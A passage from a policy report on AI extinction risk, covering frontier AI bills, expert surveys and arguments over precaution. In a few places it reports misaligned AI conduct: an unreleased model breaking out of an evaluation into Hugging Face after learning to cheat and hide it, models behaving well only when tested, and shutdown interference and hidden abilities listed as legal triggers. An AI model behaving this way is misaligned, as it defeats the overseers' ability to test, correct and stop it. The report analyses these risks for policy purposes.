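China's government can stop an AI service more easily than any American state can, but its binding rules mostly address dangers other than existential risks. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot tells people, including about politics. The measures don't apply to the research and development of AI that a company hasn't offered to the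 Chinese public.

Chinese officials take the more extreme risks seriously on paper. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses both loss of control and the use of AI to get knowledge about weapons of mass harm. But companies don't have to follow the framework, so China has done little about these risks beyond making announcements.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the government repeated the promise in the King's Speech after Labour won the election, but no bill has followed. Ministers have since argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That might work for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, but it's hard to see which existing regulator would deal with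 a model that escaped its developer's control before anyone had used it. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only with the companies' agreement.

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required AI developers to report their largest training runs to the US government. Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

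The main federal measure since then is the White House Accord, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it did not rule out future regulation. A company that ignored its auditors would be breaking a promise to the president, but it would not be breaking the law. Developers also let intelligence agencies examine models before release, under an arrangement that is not legally binding either.

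In March the White House also sent Congress a legislative framework. According to AP, the White House called on lawmakers to protect children, stop electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these measures would do much to prevent an AI takeover.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July 2026. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful systems can shut them down.

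The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that offer such a system to others and made at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security.

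The secretary of homeland security could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. Defying it would cost up to $20 million a day. At the maximum penalty, a company that had earned only $500 million from the system in a year would lose that much in 25 days, but a much bigger one might be able to pay for a long time.

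Despite the bill's name, the secretary could order a shutdown only after certain events, not just because a model looked dangerous. At least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would count if the AI caused them by doing something its developer or operator didn't intend. It would also count if a system interfered with an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities from a monitor, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended. The last is so broad that it could include ordinary malfunctions, but if officials used it sensibly, they could step in after a warning sign and before anyone died.

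A bigger weakness is that the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover an incident like that. It arguably would, because the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, and an environment is no longer controlled once an AI has broken out of it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it covers a company only for technology the company offers to others, so even a very dangerous model might be outside the law until its developer released it.

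The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. He will then join the Democratic leadership that sets the House's agenda, so the bill should have a powerful backer even if it has to be reintroduced.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the only main bill that would clearly let the government stop a model during development. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also introduced it on 23 July. Under the version Trahan's office summarised, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

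The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If the company demanded a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

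The rest of the bill is meant to help the government learn about such a risk in time. It sorts companies into three tiers:

- Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report whenever it released a new model.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit.
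- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see its unredacted records at any time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a verification organisation to tell the secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already found the problem and recommended a good enough fix. This would give it a strong reason to look hard for problems. The rule is a sensible attempt to counter the incentive that auditors in many industries have to please the companies that pay them.

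The verifiers' standard would be much weaker. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That is reasonable for a medical device with a known failure rate. But the bill doesn't say whose estimate of AI risk to use, so a verifier who put the chance of extinction at one in a million could approve a model that another verifier, who put it at one in ten, would want to stop immediately.

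Some dangerous developers could also escape most of the duties. The second and third tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $5 billion trying to build superintelligence and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, although the secretary could still issue an emergency order against it if officials learned of the danger. The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

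LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Trahan is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The two disagree partly over how far the bill should displace state laws. Trahan's new outline would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but by late November she hadn't published the full text.

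### The Senate draft and a proposed ban

Three senators spent the late summer negotiating an AI bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would give AI developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

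A power to block releases would be a big change from current American law. But the government would have to find the danger first, and a model can do harm inside a company before release. The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September, the day of the White House Accord. Cruz has since told reporters that he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

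The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Of the bills discussed here, only this one starts from a prohibition, so nobody would first have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. The law firm also reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until other federal safeguards are in place.

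Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Before the election, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. They might get them, since Giella counts AI among the few subjects with support in both parties. But in early December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

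The table compares the main laws and bills that apply directly to developers.

| Law or bill | Does it name catastrophic harm? | Does it apply before training? | Can an authority stop a model? | Is it in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as part of "systemic risk" | Partly: a company may have to notify the Commission before training ends | Yes, on the EU market | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
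| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | No express power | No, it starts in January 2027 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Not as a main concern | No | Yes, if it is a public service | Yes, since August 2023 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | Yes, after an incident outside testing | No, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes | From the start of training | Yes, including during development | No, in committee |
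| Senate draft, as reported | Yes | No, it focuses on release | Yes, before release | No, and no published text |

### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet. None of these laws has led to a well-known penalty against a frontier developer over catastrophic risk.

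The most prominent dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two disagreed about what the framework meant. If a court ever has to settle a case like this, a company could benefit from having written its framework unclearly.

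### Early action or weak action?

Governments have regulated AI faster than most past technologies. Congress passed the first national law on car safety in 1966, nearly 60 years after Ford started selling the Model T. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the act first applied to general-purpose models four years later. California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators acted before any AI disaster on the scale these laws describe, and while many experts were still telling them the danger was imaginary.

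The laws may also have more effect than their penalties alone would. When a company has to publish its safety plan, journalists, investors and its own staff can hold it to that plan. Incident reports could show officials that a problem is getting worse while there is still time to act. A developer that expects the European Commission to keep an unsafe model out of Europe has less reason to spend billions on training it. Starting with disclosure also makes sense if nobody yet knows which safeguards work, because a detailed rule could lock in the wrong ones.

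None of the laws in the table that are now in force would let an authority halt a training run simply because it was dangerous. The EU can keep a model off its market, China can suspend a public service, and California can fine a company for breaking its own rules. A government that saw a catastrophe coming might try to use general emergency powers, but it would have to recognise the danger and find a legal basis quickly. The FRONTIER Act would provide that basis in the United States. It would also make its own emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would need to draft those provisions carefully.

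Cars were also easier to regulate by trial and error, because everyone could count the deaths and lawmakers had decades to learn from their mistakes. Nuclear technology is closer to what people worried about extinction fear, and Congress put it under federal control in 1946. Companies later needed a licence to build a reactor, whereas frontier developers in the United States don't need one to train a model, however capable they expect it to be.

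Governments have acted early, but their rules still provide little protection. Sanders, quoted by WFTV, says Congress is "way, way, way behind where it should be", and Christiano's forecast supports that view. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, companies would have until January 2028 to publish their first frameworks and hire their first auditors. By then, less than two years would remain of the three in which Christiano thinks an AI takeover is a high risk.

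## Is the risk too uncertain to justify doing more?

Christiano's deadline matters only if the danger is real, and many well-informed people doubt that it is. If they're right, weak laws and pledges that companies can withdraw may be a sensible response to a speculative risk, and there is little or no lag to explain. Some doubters expect AI to spread too slowly to catch anyone unprepared, while others think current methods will never produce human-level intelligence. Critics also object that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of extinction, or that talking about it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

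### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity did?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for calm in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) explains that they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. Such technologies change the world a great deal but take decades to do it, because someone has to turn a new ability into a product and people then have to change how they work. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to test it, insure it and retrain its staff. If powerful AI arrives in this way, small failures should come before large ones, and governments will have time to learn from the small ones.

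The blogger oliviahelens disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but summarizes their policy advice in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They say governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal and rely on resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover. They think drastic controls designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control a superintelligence without first aligning it. Some evidence on speed supports the reply. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that at least 700 million use leading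 systems every week. But that use includes simple tasks such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption in high-stakes uses such as running a power station.

A bigger problem for them is that loss of control might not depend on how fast AI spreads. An AI system can help build its successor even if only the company that made it uses it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects evidence that AI is already contributing to AI research. When Anthropic compared people and AI systems on research decisions in April 2026, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic's researchers also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, though the paper gives reasons to think they overstated this.

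Runaway acceleration of AI research remains unproven. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that even systems that rewrite their own code haven't demonstrated a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Company researchers may know something that academics don't, or people who already believed in explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies.

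The two camps agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress. They predict that AI will behave mostly like a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, if it ever does, and will stay unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability through at least 2029. So the two camps mostly disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon. If it isn't, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice looks sound.

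### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun, who now runs the company AMI Labs, thinks the leading companies are taking the wrong approach. He told students in Paris in September 2026 that large language models are very limited and aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). A language model essentially learns to predict the next word. LeCun wants to build systems that form an internal picture of their surroundings and anticipate how the physical world will change. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

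Many researchers agree with LeCun that something is missing. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% of the sample must have held both views, and they seem to think that the breakthrough has happened or will come soon. I wouldn't put weight on the exact figures, because this was a small poll run by a media company, but it does show that researchers can think AGI needs a new idea without thinking we have plenty of time.

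LeCun's criticism is also limited to language models, which are only one route to powerful AI. If his own approach works, AMI Labs or a rival could build a machine that understands the world better than people do, and the flaws of language models are no reason to think this machine would be safe. A system also doesn't need human-like intelligence to help someone make a pathogen. LeCun could still be right that today's models will stall, but the freelance-job results that Christiano cites show no sign of that yet.

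### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

In November 2026 the Breakthrough Journal published an essay against "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones, and admit they have no special expertise in AI. They think people should examine how AI could cause a catastrophe before trusting an estimate of its probability.

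Their best example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads, but found it plausible that an AI could wipe people out by secretly producing vast amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. The question is fair, and it suggests that even careful analysts are partly guessing.

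They are less convincing when they call misalignment an incoherent idea. They object that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys its instructions by hacking a website to solve a problem. But a model that helps a terrorist does what its user wants and its developer forbids, while a model that hacks a website may be doing something nobody wanted. The fear of losing control is based on cases like the hacking. That fear doesn't depend on machines being conscious or on people agreeing about what humanity values.

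The writers also note that every high-profile incident happened while developers were training or testing models at their limits. Yet their own account of the Hugging Face break-in describes something like what safety researchers have long feared. Training rewarded cheating that went undetected, so the models learned to cheat and cover it up, then used these tactics somewhere new.

Müller and Spielkamp make a more general objection to the numbers in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems. They call the numbers false precision. People can work out the odds of a coin by tossing it many times, but nobody can rerun the arrival of AGI, so its probabilities are only the personal judgements of the experts someone happened to ask.

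Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, partly agrees with this objection. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate". Officials still have to decide whether to act, and if they do nothing because they can't calculate the risk, they are in effect treating it as small. The objection does rule out any policy that makes sense at a 15% risk but not at 5%, because nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

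The Breakthrough writers, too, think developers and governments both need to account for the real risks. They want more attention paid to plausible catastrophes, such as an AI-enabled nuclear war that leaves survivors.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Müller and Spielkamp object to the method of calculation as well as the numbers. They argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless series of future generations gives a result that outweighs any harm affecting only people alive today, including violations of their rights. They add that the focus on extinction suits AI companies, because it lets them look responsible without threatening their business models. They also point out that Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but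 want attention on systems that already exist.

Their argument works against some philosophers, but the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the 1% is roughly right, an official who cares only about the current population has plenty of reason to worry.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and the warnings of catastrophe didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms.

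The experiments measured what ordinary people worry about, though, while AlgorithmWatch mostly criticises funders and politicians. Legislators have limited time, and any they spend on superintelligence is unavailable for problems such as discrimination in hiring. Some measures help with both kinds of harm. For example, an independent auditor with good access might find a biased model or a deceptive one. Others, such as licences for giant training runs, would do little for someone an algorithm has wrongly rejected for a job.

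### What do AI researchers believe?

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before almost all the events this report describes. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals, and got 2,052 responses (about 10%). It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

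In 2023, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

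The response rate was 10%, and worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. Korzekwa, who co-wrote the paper on the 2023 round, and his colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the opinions of people who didn't reply are unknown. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier developers, which now publish less at these venues.

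Wording can change the answers a lot. The survey's median date for a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date for when they could automate every occupation was 2098. These milestones are so similar that the 56-year gap makes it hard to take either date literally. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised an earlier round for how it framed its extinction question, but combining the three versions of that question barely moved the mean.

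Respondents also disagreed on what to do. Asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. More were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios. By 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best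 humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable to the higher AI Impacts results, because the questions differ. Here, a takeover counts only if it kills at least a tenth of the world's population, while the AI Impacts question doesn't require any deaths. The institute's table also shows how much the estimates depend on the speed of progress, and that speed is what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

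Combining the two scenarios into one overall risk would require an estimate of how likely each is, and an earlier result from the panel doesn't provide one. Readers took that result to mean that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But according to a correction in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. An expert who expects 23% of colleagues to say so might think the scenario itself very unlikely.

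Estimates depend just as much on how catastrophe is defined. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if little changed. That is far above the 1% in the table, but the study counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The experts thought only five risks would stay above 10% if practical safeguards were in place, including dangerous capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

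### What a median does and doesn't tell you

Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". This is a loose reading of AI Impacts' survey result. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and it gave no time frame.

A median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents answered 10% or more and at least half answered 10% or less. It doesn't mean most researchers think the risk is about 10%. If five experts answered 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 50%, their median would be 10% and their mean 18.2%, close to the survey's results, but only one of them would think the risk was around 10%. If the two most worried experts changed their answers to 11% and 12%, the median would stay at 10% and the mean would fall to 6.8%. A government that didn't know which expert to trust should care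 more about the mean, because it would reflect that change. But a few extreme answers can also pull the mean up.

The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction or disempowerment isn't confined to a fringe, and it is wrong to say that AI researchers consider the risk negligible. But the survey doesn't measure the risk itself or show which precautions governments should take.

Estimates from individuals are even harder to use because they often answer different questions and so can't be meaningfully averaged. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gave no time limit in the interview that *Will AI kill us all—or just make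 mathematicians obsolete?* cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only with no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a version of the AI Impacts question, ten times the 2023 survey's median, probably in part because worried people chose to attend. When the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and some said too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

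### The evidence dilemma

If governments wait for better evidence of the risks, it might not come in time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

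The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues found good real-world evidence of harm from AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems didn't yet have the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Sceptics can fairly cite this judgement, but they should also cite the finding that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests could produce reassuring evidence until it becomes dangerous.

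The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma adds to the evidence dilemma by implying that waiting makes action harder. For example, a government can restrict a model that three laboratories use much more easily than one that runs its hospitals, tax system and army.

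Collingridge favoured decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. This is good advice for choosing between safeguards, and it gives sceptics a reason to prefer a temporary order to a permanent ban. It also counts against building an AI system that people might be unable to switch off.

### When is it cheaper to wait?

An example shows how good the warning would have to be. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and always works, a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, and the probability of a catastrophe without the precaution is 1%. A government that acts now pays 1 unit.

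A government that waits may get a usable warning, one that comes early enough and is clear enough for it to act. Let q be the probability of such a warning if a catastrophe is on its way. With the warning, the government pays 1 for the precaution and avoids the catastrophe. Without it, the government loses 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

0.01 × [1,000(1 − q) + q] = 10(1 − q) + 0.01q

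If q is 0.5, waiting costs about 5, five times as much as acting. Waiting costs less only if q is above about 0.90, even though there's a 99% chance that the precaution will prove unnecessary.

The answer changes a lot with the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | How likely a usable warning must be before waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 90% |
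| The catastrophe has a 10% probability | About 99% |
| The catastrophe has a 0.1% probability | Any chance at all |
| The precaution costs 5 | About 50% |
| The precaution costs 10 | Any chance at all |
| The precaution works half the time | About 80% |
| The precaution works one time in ten | Any chance at all |

Sceptics can therefore dispute the case for precaution in several ways. LeCun would say the probability is far below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would say a usable warning is very likely and drastic precautions would do more harm than good. AlgorithmWatch would count neglected present harms among the downsides of precaution, and others would add medical discoveries delayed by slower AI progress. Müller and Spielkamp could also point out that whoever chooses the size of the catastrophe can determine the result. If the assumed loss is a million instead of 1,000, for example, waiting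 requires a 99.99% chance of a warning.

I find the optimistic view of warnings the hardest of these to accept. Someone has to notice the danger, officials have to believe it, and they have to act before it's too late. Even if each step has a 95% chance of going right, and the last two depend only on the step before, the chance that all three go right is about 86%, which isn't good enough in the original example. Some forecasters on the institute's panel expect warning events to lead to protective rules before AI kills a tenth of humanity. But the panel's median expert gives only a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, though governments may not need to.

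Collingridge's point also applies here. If late precautions cost 10 times as much as early ones, the threshold in the original example rises only from 90% to 91%, because the government pays for them only in the rare case where the danger is real. If they cost 100 times as much, waiting is never cheaper. A warning that comes too late for precautions to work isn't usable.

The example also gives sceptics a reason to support some regulation. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected loss from waiting falls by about 1 unit, the full cost of the precaution. So a government that intends to wait should be willing to pay quite a lot for independent tests and incident reports, which make a usable warning more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's goal of reducing uncertainty also supports these measures. Doubt about the risk can justify not imposing a ban or requiring a licence to train models, but it is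 a weak reason to leave tests voluntary.

### Does doubt explain what officials and executives do?

Doubt about the risk fits some officials' behaviour well. Trump says he has no concerns about extinction from AI, and he has favoured voluntary arrangements. But his behaviour doesn't show a general dislike of controls. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. His administration has acted on a danger it believes in and left one it doesn't believe in to voluntary promises, as we would expect if doubt explains why it hasn't done more about extinction risk.

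Other people with government experience are more worried. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for American leadership in AI. The survey had 111 respondents (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). They included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, who don't set policy today, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey. The result still suggests that doubt about the risk isn't the only thing keeping Washington from doing more.

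The explanation fits executives much less well. Amodei has put the risk at 10–25%, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, and his company is still building more powerful models. If he believes that estimate, his reason for continuing can't be that the risk is negligible. In the worked example, a 10% risk made waiting a bad choice unless a usable warning was almost certain.

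AI executives may not believe their own warnings. If the warnings are marketing, doubt about the risk explains the executives' behaviour after all. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. LeCun holds a similar view, and told his Paris audience that people who warn of catastrophe do it partly to appear ethical. The Breakthrough piece mentions another suspicion, that companies call for a slower pace because they want to spend less on a race none of them can win.

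The marketing theory doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell say the same things. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He also said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The AI Impacts survey included few researchers from frontier companies. That is usually a weakness, but here it means that the median of 10% comes largely from people who don't work for the companies accused of marketing.

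Some suspicion is still healthy. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in one interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and many work on safety.

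These interviews also suggest a different reason to carry on. One Google DeepMind researcher, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Someone can believe this sincerely and still be wrong, especially when their salary and career depend on it. But the position is coherent, because if others will build the technology anyway, a careful person or company may make things safer by taking part. On this view, executives carry on mainly because of what their rivals would do without them, rather than because they doubt the danger. Irving, however, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own.

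## Does competition make companies cut back on safety?

An AI company that spends three months on extra precautions gives its rivals that time to overtake it. Every company might prefer that all of them took more care, but none can make that happen by being careful alone. Two mathematical models describe how such a race could end in disaster even if everyone in it is rational and understands the danger. Both rest on assumptions that only partly fit today's AI industry.

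### How much safety would a company in a race choose?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, m. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

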